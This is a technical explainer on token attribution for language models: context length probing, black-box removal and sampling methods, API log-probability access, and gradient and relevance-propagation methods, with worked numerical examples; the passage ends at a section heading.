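A document of 10,000 tokens has about 9.5 million combinations of target token and context length if contexts go up to 1,000 tokens. Running the model separately on each would be hopeless, but a causal model predicts a next token at every position of its input, so one run covers many combinations:

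1. Place a window of L tokens at the start of the document.
2. Run the model on the window. The prediction after the first token has a context of length 1, the prediction after the second has a context of length 2, and so on up to L.
3. Store these predictions, move the window one token to the right and repeat. Near the end of the document the windows get shorter.

A document of N tokens takes N runs, or 10,000 in this case, and the runs take a lot of computation. A model generating text normally saves work by storing its results for earlier tokens. Here each step drops the earliest token, and the stored results for all the later tokens depend on it, so the model has to recompute them. Cífka and Liutkus report that their experiments took 318 processor-core-days, including discarded runs, and that the stored predictions filled 2 terabytes.

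Moving the window k tokens at a time reduces the computation by a factor of k. Averages over the document still cover every context length, but each target gets only one score per block of k tokens.

The window does not reduce the number of model calls needed to explain one answer at the end of a prompt, because each context length then needs its own run. With 100 sentences as units, this takes 101 calls, as many as leave-one-out. The calls are shorter on average, so they process about half as many tokens.

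### What longer contexts add

Cífka and Liutkus tested the method on GPT-2 (117 million parameters), GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion) and GPT-J (6.1 billion), with contexts of up to 1,023 tokens. They used eight English documents, totalling 20,672 tokens, from fiction, an online manual and European Parliament proceedings. Most of the improvement in prediction came from lengthening the context from 8 to 256 tokens.

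With a short context, proper nouns were the hardest words for GPT-J to predict, but beyond 162 tokens it predicted them better than common nouns and kept improving. This may be because a name is hard to guess until the text has mentioned it. The average size of the importance scores fell with distance, roughly as a power law.

Eight documents and three old models are thin evidence, but later work finds a similar decline over much longer texts. In *Self-similar Organization of Information in Language*, Lufkin, Dawes and Krishnamurthy (2026) tested four Qwen3.5 and Llama 3.1 models on 500 books and 500 scientific documents of up to 131,008 tokens. They doubled the context length repeatedly and gave the model each context as a fresh input, with no text before it. They measured the log-probability of the next 32 tokens rather than a KL divergence. The gain from each doubling is the same kind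 of quantity as an importance score, but it applies to a block of text instead of one token, and the gains add up in the same way.

Prediction improved with every doubling of the context length, with no sign of levelling off. The gains shrank as a power law with exponents between 0.27 and 0.38, so each doubling brought roughly 80% of the improvement of the one before. Each doubling adds twice as many tokens as the last, so the average gain per token falls to about 40% when the distance doubles. A long stretch of distant text can therefore improve the prediction considerably even though each token in it gets a score close to zero. For long documents, it seems better to score paragraphs or pages than individual tokens.

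The effect of added context depends on the kind of text. Lufkin and colleagues found that for computer code, the gain from each doubling of context stays flat up to about a kilobyte. For proofs in Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics, the gain peaks at a few hundred bytes. In *Large language models and the entropy of English*, Scheibner, Smith and Bialek (2025) averaged the loss by position in the text instead of cutting contexts. The loss kept falling out to about 10,000 characters on web pages but seemed to level off on poems.

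An average gain could come from a small improvement in every prediction or a large one in a few. In *Short-Context Dominance*, Vakilian, Wang and colleagues (2025) examined individual predictions by Llama 3, Mistral and Qwen2 models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They kept only the cases where the model predicted the true next token correctly and confidently, then looked for the shortest context that still let it do so. In 75% to 80% of these cases, the last 96 tokens were enough, even in documents of up to 7,000 tokens.

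The necessary context was longer when the whole distribution had to stay close to the full-context one, as measured by a symmetric divergence related to KL, than when only the top prediction had to stay the same. So a KL-based score can credit distant text that changes the probabilities of other words without changing the model's top prediction.

To check whether distant text affected a prediction, Vakilian and colleagues use only two context lengths, comparing the prediction from the last 32 tokens with the one from the full context. Measured against a test that uses the true next token, this comparison identified 80% to 90% of the predictions that depended on distant text and wrongly flagged fewer than 10% of the others. Running the model on the short context as well adds about 6% to 8% to the generation time for a 6,000-token input.

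### Interpreting a score

A's score of 0 means that A added nothing once the model had B and the question, not that the model ignores A. As with other removal methods, the scores would be the same whichever copy the model used.

The fixed order has the opposite effect when two facts are useful only together. Suppose A says that an architect finished her only bridge in 1932, B names her as the architect of the bridge in the question, and either sentence alone leaves the probability of "1932" at 0.1. B enters the context first and scores 0, then A enters and scores 1.76. The farther sentence gets all the credit here, whereas the nearer one gets it when the two are interchangeable. A sentence that scores 0 may therefore be a redundant copy or an indispensable half of the evidence.

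Scores can also be negative. Suppose B wrongly gives the year as 1957, and the model gives "1932" a probability of 0.01 with B alone but still 0.9 with A and B together. Adding B raises the divergence from 1.76 to 3.82, so B scores −2.06. A then scores 3.82, more than twice the total, because adding A also reverses the effect of B. Distant text can make real predictions worse too. *Don't Stop Long-Context Continual Pre-Training Too Early* (Qiao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses Llama 3.1 8B to pick out tokens in long government reports that the model predicts better from a local chunk of about 4,000 tokens than from the full context. The paper tracks these tokens separately when measuring how well other models use long inputs.

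*Distractor-Aware Truncation* (2026) supports attributing a jump in a prediction at some context length to the text added at that point rather than to the length itself, at least when that text contains the answer. A Claude Opus model answered questions about facts buried in long filler text. On one task, its accuracy with the full text was 0.95 to 1.00. Cutting the text to a quarter of its length without regard to content lowered accuracy to 0.30, but accuracy was 0.95 after a cut to the same nominal length that kept the relevant facts.

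### Whether the shortened text looks natural to the model

A passage that starts mid-sentence has no gaps, but it could still be out of distribution. Cífka and Liutkus argue that it isn't for large language models, because developers usually joined their training documents end to end and cut the result into chunks of 1,024 or 2,048 tokens. The models were therefore trained on plenty of text that started at an arbitrary point. Cífka and Liutkus suggest that models trained differently may need retraining or fine-tuning.

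Their argument still holds in part. *The Announcement Carries the Cue* (Freeburg, 2026) notes that most pre-training still uses a window of 8,192 tokens, which splits *Moby-Dick* into 35 fragments. But developers often add a later training stage for long inputs, and they may prepare the text for it differently. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes such a stage, which splits fewer documents and prevents tokens from attending to other documents in the same sequence. A model trained this way has probably seen fewer long passages that begin in the middle of a document.

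The special token that many models expect at the start of the input is a more serious problem. *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (2025) trained models of about 120 million parameters in several ways. One model, trained with a start token always in first position, had a loss of 2.69 with the token and 7.56 without it. The loss of a model trained without a fixed start token barely changed. If a user removes the start token along with the text, every shortened context will look much worse than it should, and the start token will get a huge score when it is finally added.

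Putting the start token in front of every shortened passage fixes this problem. For the same reason, it is safer with a chat model to keep the instructions and formatting tokens in place and lengthen only the user's document. Vakilian and colleagues keep the full input and hide the earlier part with attention masks. This also preserves each token's position, but it requires white-box access.

### KL divergence or log-probability

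The KL version needs the probability of every token in the vocabulary at every context length, which commercial services rarely return. A simpler version scores each context token by how much it raises the log-probability of the target, so it needs only the target's probability at each length. In the original bridge prompt, it gives B a score of ln 9, or about 2.20, and A a score of 0.

The KL score is the average of these log-probability scores over all possible next tokens, weighted by their full-context probabilities. B raises the log-probability of "1932" by 2.20 and lowers that of a wrong answer by 2.20, so the KL score is 0.9 × 2.20 − 0.1 × 2.20 = 1.76. *Intrinsic Entropy of Context Length Scaling in LLMs* (2025) derives a related result for an ideal predictor, whose probabilities match the true statistics of the text. For such a predictor, the KL divergence caused by shortening the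 context, averaged over a lot of text, equals the average increase in loss on the actual next tokens.

For a single output, the two versions of the score can have opposite signs. If the model samples a wrong year, B's KL score is still 1.76, because it describes the whole prediction, but its log-probability score is −2.20, because B made that year less likely. The log-probability score is the relevant one for explaining why the model wrote the wrong year. To explain generated text, Cífka and Liutkus also suggest a measure that depends on the generated token.

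### Compared with attention and saliency maps

Cífka and Liutkus call their method complementary to attention maps and to saliency maps, which usually score tokens by gradients. They mean that it measures something different and doesn't replace them. Attention weights and gradients describe the model's computation on the full input, whereas an importance score compares the model's predictions on two inputs, one with the token and one that starts just after it. In the bridge prompt, A could have large attention weights and a large gradient but an importance score of 0, and all three could be correct.

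They consider the method most promising for finding long-range dependencies. A distant token gets a high score only if it adds something missing from the nearer text, whereas an attention map can highlight a distant token even if its content is repeated a line before the answer. They did not test whether their scores are faithful or compare them with attention or gradient scores on the same text, so the case for using the methods together rests on the methods' definitions and a few examples.

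## Explaining models that return only text or vary from run to run

The methods described so far mostly measure how editing the prompt changes the probability of a fixed answer. A commercial service may not return that probability, and some of the strongest models return only text. The text can also vary between runs of the same prompt, so a difference between the answers to the original and edited prompts may not come from the edit.

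### What commercial services return

OpenAI's chat completion interface can return log-probabilities for output tokens but not for prompt tokens, according to its reference page, *Create chat completion*. This is a serious gap, because the usual way to score a fixed answer is to put it in the model's input and read the probability of each of its tokens. For output tokens, a user in *Why doesn't the Responses API support logprobs?*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, confirms that a request for the 20 most likely tokens at each position works with GPT-4.1 nano.

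The list of alternatives helps when the answer is a single token. In the bridge prompt, a user can delete a sentence, request one new token and look for "1932" among the 20 listed. If it is missing, its probability is at most 1/21, or 4.8%, because 20 other tokens are at least as likely. Its probability was 0.9 before the deletion, so its log-probability must have fallen by at least 2.9. With a longer answer, the model may pick a token that differs from the original answer, and the probabilities of all later tokens then depend on the wrong text. The original tokens may also be too unlikely to make the list, which is why Monteiro Paes and colleagues assume access to probabilities for the whole vocabulary when they use log-probability.

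Reasoning models, which write reasoning before they answer, restrict access to log-probabilities further. A setting called reasoning effort controls how much reasoning they write. According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.4*, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 return log-probabilities only when the effort is "none", and the original GPT-5 models never do. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* applies the same rule to the GPT-6 family. GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna have the "none" setting, but GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol don't, so they never return log-probabilities. OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026) confirms that Astra doesn't return them. Its entry for GPT-6.2, released on 17 November, doesn't mention log-probabilities.

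Turning reasoning off to get probabilities also changes what the user is explaining. With reasoning on, the prompt affects the answer partly through the reasoning text. With reasoning off, the model may give a different answer, or give the same answer because of different parts of the prompt.

Other companies set their own rules for access to log-probabilities. In *OpenAI API compatibility and logprobs*, Jiri_Podivin reported an error when requesting them from Gemini 2.0 Flash through Google's OpenAI-compatible interface, and a reply confirmed that this interface did not support them yet. The exchange is weak evidence about Google's current service because it covers an old model and only one of Google's interfaces.

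| What the user can get | Black-box methods that work |
| --- | --- |
| Probability of any text, over the whole vocabulary | all of the removal methods and context length probing, for answers of any length |
| Output tokens with 20 alternatives | the same removal methods for one-token answers, and the log-probability version of context length probing |
| Text only | removal methods that compare answers, or repeated sampling |

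A user who sees only text can still estimate the probability of a short answer by running the prompt many times and counting how often that answer appears. OpenAI's interface allows up to 128 answers per request and charges for all of them. With 100 answers per prompt, the bridge probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 each have a standard error of 0.03, so the drop of 0.8 has a standard error of about 0.04. Counting doesn't work for a long answer, because its exact wording may never appear again.

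### Turning an answer into a number

For longer answers, Monteiro Paes and colleagues compare texts by similarity, as mentioned earlier, within a framework called MExGen. Their term for a function that turns the model's output into a number is a scalarizer, and they tested several that need only text:

- **Embedding similarity** turns each answer into one vector and takes the cosine of the angle between the two vectors.
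- **BERTScore** gives every token in both answers its own vector, matches similar tokens across the answers and scores how well they match.
- **BARTScore** gives the new answer to a second language model and measures how likely that model is to write the original answer.
- **Entailment** uses a model trained to judge whether one text implies another, here in both directions.

These measures can disagree about whether anything important has changed. For example, deleting a sentence from the input might change the output from "The bridge opened in 1932" to "The bridge opened in 1957". Embedding similarity will probably stay high because only the year is different, whereas a good entailment model should find that neither sentence implies the other.

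MExGen limits the number of model calls by starting with large units. It scores sentences first, splits the highest-scoring ones into phrases or words, and then scores the resulting mixture. In the summarisation tests, it split at most three sentences. If an article has 30 sentences of five phrases each and the method uses ten altered prompts per unit, the first round takes 300 calls. After three sentences are split, scoring the 27 remaining sentences and 15 phrases takes another 420, for a total of 720. Scoring all 150 phrases from the start would take 1,500.

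Its two main algorithms, C-LIME and L-SHAP, keep the number of calls proportional to the number of units. C-LIME fits a linear surrogate as LIME does, but with about ten altered prompts per unit and at most three units removed at once. L-SHAP approximates a unit's Shapley value using only its neighbours. In the tests, it removed each set of up to two of the four nearest units, once with the unit itself present and once without it. There are 11 such sets, including the empty set, so each unit needs at most 22 calls.

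L-SHAP and C-LIME can both miss a repeated fact. If sentences A and B in the bridge prompt are more than two units apart, L-SHAP never removes them together, so it gives each a score of 0, as leave-one-out does. C-LIME can remove both, but if it removes three random sentences from a 30-sentence prompt, they include both copies less than 1% of the time.

Monteiro Paes and colleagues tested MExGen on news summaries from the XSUM and CNN/Daily Mail datasets and on SQuAD, a set of questions about short passages. They removed the highest-scoring text first and plotted how far the output measure fell. The table gives the area under this curve over the first 20% of tokens removed, and higher is better. PartitionSHAP, the comparison method, is the default for text in the SHAP software library and gives tokens in the same cluster the same score.

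| Dataset and model | PartitionSHAP | Leave-one-out | L-SHAP | C-LIME |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| XSUM, DistilBART | 10.7 | 14.1 | 14.7 | 14.7 |
| XSUM, Flan-UL2 | 20.0 | 18.4 | 21.2 | 21.3 |
| CNN/Daily Mail, DistilBART | 9.7 | 13.2 | 14.7 | 13.5 |
| CNN/Daily Mail, Flan-UL2 | 30.7 | 28.3 | 30.8 | 31.7 |
| SQuAD, Flan-T5-Large | 59.4 | 59.9 | 59.9 | 61.2 |

The numbers are comparable only within a row, because the output measure differs between models. The team used log-probability for DistilBART (306 million parameters) and Flan-T5-Large (770 million). Flan-UL2 (20 billion) returned only text, so they used a measure that behaves almost exactly like BARTScore. In those text-only rows, C-LIME outperforms PartitionSHAP by only 3% to 7%, and leave-one-out does worse than PartitionSHAP. All the large gains are on DistilBART, the smallest model.

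Log-probability was the most dependable scalarizer. Explanations of DistilBART's summaries that used it did well whether the test measured log-probability, BERTScore or BARTScore. Among the text-only scalarizers, BERTScore gave the rankings closest to those from log-probability on XSUM, so it seems a reasonable substitute when probabilities aren't available.

### What practitioners found convincing

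In a study by Monteiro Paes and colleagues, more participants preferred explanations that used BERTScore in place of log probabilities. The study showed 88 machine-learning practitioners at a large technology company XSUM articles, DistilBART's summaries and highlighted explanations, and asked which explanation better showed how the model had produced the summary. With C-LIME, 54.5% chose the BERTScore version and 35.2% the log-probability version. With L-SHAP, the split was 60.2% to 34.1%. The rest saw no difference.

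The participants could see the article and the summary but not the model's computation, so they could judge only plausibility, meaning whether the highlighted text looked like a sensible source for the summary. Their other choices also matched the removal tests poorly. They rated C-LIME significantly above L-SHAP, although the two had tied at 14.7 on the same model and dataset. They did not significantly prefer C-LIME to PartitionSHAP, which had scored only 10.7.

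The survey used ten articles and the removal tests used 100, so some of the mismatch could come from the choice of articles. Monteiro Paes and colleagues acknowledge that the survey measured perception rather than fidelity, but they still take the result to imply that text-only access may sometimes lose nothing. That may be true for explanations meant to satisfy readers, but the survey can't support it for explanations meant to find what drove the output.

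### Telling an edit's effect from chance

MExGen's similarity scores are hard to interpret if the model's answers vary even when the prompt stays the same. Language models usually choose each token at random according to its probability, and a setting called temperature controls how often they pick unlikely ones. Lowering it makes answers more repeatable, but GPT-6 Astra doesn't support a custom temperature. OpenAI also has a "seed" setting meant to make sampling repeatable, but it is deprecated and doesn't guarantee identical answers.

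Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2025), in *Visualizing token importance for black-box language models*, instead treat the variation as something to measure. Their method, Distribution-Based Sensitivity Analysis (DBSA), compares many answers to two versions of a prompt:

1. Generate a set of answers to the original prompt (40 in the published code).
2. Replace one word with a near neighbour, such as "accused" with "charged", and generate another set.
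3. Turn every answer into an embedding and measure the distance between each pair.
4. Compute the energy distance, which is the effect size: E = 2 × (mean distance between the sets) − (mean distance within the first set) − (mean distance within the second set).
5. Shuffle all the answers into two new sets many times and recompute E. The p-value is the share of shuffles in which E is at least as large as the real one.

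DBSA repeats this for several neighbours of each word and averages the results. (The paper's formula for E uses similarities, which would reverse its sign. The code uses distances.)

For example, suppose a model outputs "yes" or "no" to indicate whether a contract clause is enforceable. Let the distance between two answers be 0 if they agree and 1 if they don't. The original prompt produces three "yes" answers and one "no". After one word changes, the model produces one "yes" and three "no" answers.

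Of the 16 pairs with one answer from each set, 10 disagree, so the mean distance between the sets is 0.625. Within each set, 6 of the 16 ordered pairs disagree (counting each answer paired with itself), which gives 0.375. The effect size is

E = 2 × 0.625 − 0.375 − 0.375 = 0.5

There are 70 ways to divide the eight answers into two sets of four, and 34 of them give an E of at least 0.5. The p-value is therefore 0.49, so a difference this large could easily be chance. With 40 answers per prompt and the same proportions (30 to 10 for the first prompt and 10 to 30 for the second), E is still 0.5 but the p-value falls below 0.0001. E measures how much the answers changed, while the p-value also depends on how many answers the user collected.

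A prompt of 100 different words with three neighbours each requires 12,040 answers, even if the user generates the 40 answers to the original prompt only once. Testing 100 words at the 5% level would also produce about five false positives if none of the words mattered. DBSA also averages each word's p-values across its neighbours, and testing that average at the 5% level may not give a 5% error rate.

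Swapping words measures something different from deleting them. An essential word can score close to 0 if its synonym works equally well, while a high score may mean that the model is too sensitive to phrasing. Rauba and colleagues define sensitivity as the change in the answers divided by the size of the change in the word, but their algorithm leaves out the division, so a word can get a higher score just because its closest synonym is a poor match.

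DBSA may be most useful for finding when a model's answers depend on words that should be irrelevant. In one of Rauba and colleagues' examples, a model's answers to a legal question change with the person's name. In another, none of the five highest-scoring words in a patient's notes has a statistically significant effect. They interpret this as stability, but it could also mean that 40 answers were too few to detect a small effect.

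Rauba and colleagues give examples and test their design choices, but they do not benchmark their method against others because they consider the task new and poorly suited to benchmarking. Cosine distance and two other distance measures gave similar word rankings. Rankings from different models agreed only weakly, with a correlation of 0.14 between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and a highest correlation of 0.44 among seven models. Rauba and colleagues attribute this to real differences between the models, but sampling noise could also lower the correlations. Comparing two runs of the same model would help to separate these explanations.

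### Shapley values for random answers

Randomness in a model's answers also affects Shapley values. In *llmSHAP*, Naudot, Sundqvist and Kampik (2025) examine which of Shapley's axioms still hold if v, the number measured for a set of units, can change each time the model runs. They consider efficiency (the adding-up property that Lundberg and Lee call local accuracy), symmetry (units with equal contributions get equal scores) and the null-player axiom (a unit that never changes v gets 0).

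Efficiency fails if v(A) changes between the calculations of the two scores. In the bridge prompt, A's Shapley value is half of v(A) − v(∅) plus half of v(A and B) − v(B), and B's value has the same form. v(A) should cancel when we add the scores, because it appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. Suppose v(A) is 0.9 when the user computes A's score and 0.7 when the user computes B's, while everything else matches the original table. A then gets 0.4 and B gets 0.5, which add up to 0.9, although the two sentences together raise v by only 0.8.

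The simplest fix is to run the model once for each set of units and cache the result. Then v(A) is the same number everywhere it appears, so it cancels. Caching also reduces the number of model calls for n units from about n × 2ⁿ to 2ⁿ, or from 10,240 to 1,024 for ten units.

| Method | Efficiency | Symmetry | Null player |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Shapley, new answer at each use | no | yes | yes |
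| Shapley, cached answers | yes | yes | yes |
| Shapley in a sliding window | no | no | yes |
| Leave-one-out | no | yes | yes |

The sliding-window method computes Shapley values for a few neighbouring units at a time while keeping the rest of the prompt unchanged, then averages the values over the windows. It breaks symmetry because two units with equal contributions can fall into different windows and receive different values.

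The guarantees in the last two columns are weaker than they seem, because the axioms apply to measured values. A sentence gets a score of 0 if adding it never changes the measured value. But when answers vary from run to run, even an irrelevant sentence will usually appear to change that value and so get a nonzero score. Caching doesn't prevent this, because the prompts with and without the sentence each get their own random answer.

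A cached explanation can therefore add up exactly and still change when the user clears the cache and reruns it. Naudot and colleagues warn that caching can make the model look less random than it is in use. In their small test on GPT-4.1 mini, the units were four to ten symptoms of a hypothetical patient. As the number of symptoms changed, similarity to the uncached Shapley scores was most stable for the cached scores and fluctuated more for leave-one-out. The uncached scores are an imperfect standard, though, because they also contain random noise.

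Averaging several answers for each set of units reduces the noise, but Naudot and colleagues point out that this doesn't restore efficiency if the user generates new answers each time a set comes up. If the user caches the averages, the scores add up exactly, and the noise in them shrinks with the square root of the number of answers per set. With ten units and 20 answers per set, this takes 20,480 answers. Repeating the whole calculation to see how much the scores still vary doubles that number.

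## Gradient-based attribution

Removal methods and context length probing run the model again for every change to the prompt. A user with white-box access can instead run the model once and then score every token with a single backward pass, regardless of the prompt's length. This pass uses backpropagation, which starts from one output number, such as the log-probability of "1932", and applies the chain rule layer by layer back to the input. The result is a gradient for each input embedding, which describes how fast the output number changes as that embedding changes. Developers use the same algorithm in training to compute gradients for the model's weights.

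### Turning a gradient into a score

A token's gradient has as many numbers as its embedding. Take a token with the very short embedding (1, 2) and the gradient (0.3, −0.4). Four common rules reduce the gradient to one score:

| Rule | Calculation | Score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| L1 norm | 0.3 + 0.4 | 0.7 |
| L2 norm | √(0.3² + 0.4²) | 0.5 |
| Mean | (0.3 − 0.4) / 2 | −0.05 |
| Dot product with the embedding | 0.3 × 1 − 0.4 × 2 | −0.5 |

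The dot product, usually called gradient times input, estimates how much the output would fall if the embedding shrank to zero, assuming the output kept changing at its current rate. The score of −0.5 means the output would rise by about 0.5, so by this estimate the token lowers the output. The mean is harder to interpret, because adding the same amount to every number in an embedding doesn't correspond to any change of word.

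Norms are never negative, so they lose the sign. If sentence B in the bridge prompt gave the wrong year, its tokens could lower the probability of "1932" and still have norms as large as those of A's tokens. Methods with the same name can also differ in whether they keep the sign. *Evaluating Saliency Methods for Neural Language Models* (2021) sums the products of gradient and embedding, which keeps it. *Explanations of Large Language Models Explain Language Representations in the Brain* (2025) takes the L2 norm of the same products, which removes it.

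Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Jacobian Scopes* that the L2 norm of the gradient is the largest change in the output, per unit of distance, that a small move of a token's embedding can cause. They use it to explain the logit of one token, the whole next-token distribution and the model's confidence. The distribution's KL divergence from the original prediction is at its minimum at the original input, so its gradient is 0 for every token and can't be used to score them. Liu and colleagues instead find the direction in which a small step of the model's final vector changes the distribution most, then measure how far each token can push the vector that way. This still takes one backward pass. In token-removal tests on two datasets and six models, the scores for the distribution and for confidence did significantly better than older gradient methods in 10 of 12 settings.

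### Noise

A gradient describes only the effect of tiny changes in the input, so small, rapid fluctuations in the model's output can affect it more than a larger, slower trend. For example, adding 0.01 × sin(100x) to a function changes its value by at most 0.01 but its slope by up to 1. Mehrpanah, Englesson and Azizpour (2025) prove more generally in *On Spectral Properties of Gradient-based Explanation Methods* that taking the gradient amplifies the parts of the output that vary fastest with the input. They tested this on image classifiers, but the mathematics doesn't depend on images.

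SmoothGrad reduces noise in the gradient by adding random numbers to the embeddings, computing the gradient, and averaging over many repetitions. The user has to choose how much random noise to add. Mehrpanah and colleagues show that, for a version that squares the gradients, two explanations of the same prediction can contradict each other when they use different amounts of added noise.

### Saturation

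The original bridge table gives the probability only when each sentence is fully present or absent. A gradient needs values in between, so let a and b run from 0 (absent) to 1 (present), and suppose that

p = 0.1 + 0.8 × min(1, a + b)

This matches all four probabilities in the table. At the full prompt, a = b = 1 and a + b = 2, well past the point where p stops rising. A small change to either number leaves p at 0.9, so both gradients are 0, as are gradient times input and every norm of the gradient. Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017) use almost the same function in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* to show that gradients and single deletions can both fail when a signal is saturated.

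A gradient can also be 0 when a deletion would have a large effect. In *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) describe a function that rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and is flat after that. At x = 2 the gradient is 0, although setting x to 0 would lower the function by 1. *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* (2026) makes the same criticism of gradients and adds second derivatives, which measure how fast the gradient changes. This should help where a function curves, but the second derivatives are also 0 on the flat part of Sundararajan, Taly and Yan's function.

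A real model's output is rarely perfectly flat, but it is nearly flat when the model is confident. The derivative of a token's log-probability with respect to its own logit is 1 − p, where p is the token's probability, so it falls from 0.5 at p = 0.5 to 0.01 at p = 0.99. Explaining the logit instead of the log-probability avoids this source of saturation, but not saturation inside the network.

### Integrated gradients

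Sundararajan and colleagues' solution, integrated gradients, adds up gradients on the way from a baseline input x′ to the real input x. For the i-th number in the input, the score is

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂xᵢ dα

where F is the output and α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. Adding the scores of all the numbers in a token's embedding gives the token's score.

For the bridge prompt, the path raises a and b together from 0 to 1, so a = b = α. The gradient of p with respect to each input is 0.8 until α reaches 0.5, and 0 after that. Each gradient averages 0.4 along the path, so each sentence gets 0.4. Shapley values give the same scores here, but the two methods can differ. For the function min(x, y) with a baseline of zero and an input of x = 1 and y = 3, integrated gradients gives x all the credit, while the Shapley value gives each input half.

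The scores always add up to F(x) − F(x′), a property called completeness. In the bridge case, 0.4 + 0.4 equals 0.9 − 0.1. Software approximates the integral by averaging gradients at evenly spaced points, and comparing the sum of the scores with F(x) − F(x′) shows how close the approximation is. With 25 points, each sentence gets 0.384, and the total of 0.768 is 4% too low. With one point, at the full input, the method reduces to gradient times input and gives 0. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually brought the error within 5%, but they used 100 to 1,000 for a translation model because it was highly non-linear.

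They also argued that integrated gradients is the only method of its kind that treats interchangeable inputs alike. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023) note in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* that later work found counterexamples to the original uniqueness claims, and they give sets of axioms that only integrated gradients satisfies.

None of these axioms determines the baseline. For text, Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a zero vector for every token because training tends to give unimportant words short embeddings. They acknowledge that a zero vector isn't a valid input. The points on the path aren't valid either, because a model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens has only 100,000 embeddings, which are isolated points in a space with thousands of dimensions. The point halfway between zero and the embedding of "1932", for example, doesn't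 correspond to any word, and the model wasn't trained on it, but the gradient there still contributes to the score.

Using a real token as the baseline makes that end of the path a valid input, but the points in between are still not valid. The choice of baseline also changes what the attribution measures, just as the choice of replacement text does for removal methods. Shrikumar and colleagues suggest choosing the baseline by asking what one wants to measure differences against.

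### DeepLIFT

DeepLIFT, Shrikumar and colleagues' method, runs the model on the input and a reference, without following a path between them, and compares each neuron's value in the two runs. Where backpropagation would use the slope at the input, DeepLIFT uses the change in a neuron's output divided by the change in its input.

In the bridge function, the sum a + b rises from 0 to 2 between the reference and the full prompt, while p rises by 0.8, so the slope is 0.8/2 = 0.4. Each sentence changes by 1, so each gets a score of 0.4. The scores add up to the change in the output, as they do with integrated gradients, but the method needs only two forward passes and one backward pass.

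This shortcut can make the scores depend on how a network computes its output. Sundararajan and colleagues give two networks that both compute max(0, x − 1 − y) for positive inputs, but one subtracts 1 from x first and the other subtracts it later. At x = 3 and y = 1, DeepLIFT gives x and y scores of 2 and −1 in the first network and 1.5 and −0.5 in the second. Integrated gradients gives 1.5 and −0.5 in both.

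### Layer-wise relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) passes shares of the output backwards instead of slopes. It starts with the output as the total "relevance" and divides each neuron's relevance among its inputs in proportion to what they contributed. If two inputs contributed 3 and 1 to a neuron with a relevance of 2, they get 1.5 and 0.5. For a neuron j whose value zⱼ is the sum of its weighted inputs wⱼᵢxᵢ plus a constant, the rule is

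Rᵢ = Σ over j of [ wⱼᵢ xᵢ / (zⱼ + ε) ] × Rⱼ

where the small number ε prevents division by zero. When a neuron applies a function to a single number, that number takes all of the neuron's relevance.

LRP scores also depend on how a network computes its output. If one neuron computes min(1, a + b), LRP assigns 0.1 of the bridge probability to the constant and passes 0.8 back to the sum a + b, which it splits into 0.4 for each sentence. But another network could compute the same function as 0.9 − 0.8 × max(0, 1 − a − b). At the full prompt, the second term is 0, so LRP assigns all the relevance to the constant and 0 to both sentences.

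Sundararajan and colleagues treat this dependence on the implementation as a defect. That seems right for the bridge example, where the score of 0 depends only on the position of a constant. It is less clear that such dependence is always a defect, because two networks could give identical probabilities while using different copies of the year, and a method that must give both the same scores can't distinguish them.

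### Special rules for attention and normalisation

LRP's proportional rule is designed for neurons that sum weighted inputs. Transformers contain other operations, and Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues (2024) developed *AttnLRP* to handle them.

Gradient times input counts an input twice when an attention head multiplies two vectors that both depend on it. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (Edin, Christensen and colleagues, 2025) gives an example. If X is 3 and a head multiplies 4X by 5X, the result is 12 × 15 = 180. Setting X to zero would remove 180, but gradient times input attributes 360 to X. AttnLRP corrects this by giving each factor half of the relevance.

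Transformers also use normalisation layers, which rescale each token's vector to a standard size. Doubling every number in the vector doesn't change the result, so the scores that gradient times input gives those numbers cancel out, and almost all the relevance disappears. AttnLRP treats the number the layer divides by as a constant, so the relevance passes through unchanged.

The softmax in attention produces positive weights even when all its inputs are zero (with four tokens, each weight would be 0.25). Part of the softmax's output therefore doesn't come from any input, and AttnLRP leaves that part unassigned. According to Achtibat and colleagues, most earlier rules that assigned all the relevance to the inputs could become numerically unstable. CP-LRP, an earlier method, avoided the problem by treating attention weights as constants, but this ignores why the model attended to one token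 rather than another. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) notes that some early versions of LRP for Transformers also left out the feed-forward networks.

Achtibat and colleagues tested AttnLRP on the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, using film reviews and next-word prediction on Wikipedia. They replaced tokens in order of their scores, first from the highest down and then from the lowest up, and measured the area between the two resulting curves. A larger area means the scores separated important tokens from unimportant ones better. They also gave Mixtral 8x7b questions about short passages and counted how often the top-scoring token was inside the marked answer.

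| Method | Film reviews | Wikipedia | Top token in the answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random | −0.01 | −0.07 | 3% |
| Gradient times input | 0.12 | 0.18 | 56% |
| SmoothGrad | 0.25 | −2.22 | 47% |
| Integrated gradients | 1.23 | 4.05 | 68% |
| AtMan | −0.20 | 3.31 | 86% |
| CP-LRP | 1.72 | 7.85 | 50% |
| AttnLRP | 2.50 | 10.93 | 96% |

Gradient times input was barely better than random on the first two tests, and SmoothGrad was clearly worse on Wikipedia. AttnLRP had the highest score on all three, although a method that combines gradients with attention weights came fairly close on Wikipedia, at 9.79. The last column measures plausibility because it assumes the model used the marked answer.

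Programmers can implement LRP as a modified backward pass. *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026) multiplies the input by a gradient computed with altered rules. Each new model design may still need its own code. To avoid this, *Always Keep Your Promises* (2025) applies LRP rules to the operations that standard software records when it computes gradients.

### When copies compete for attention

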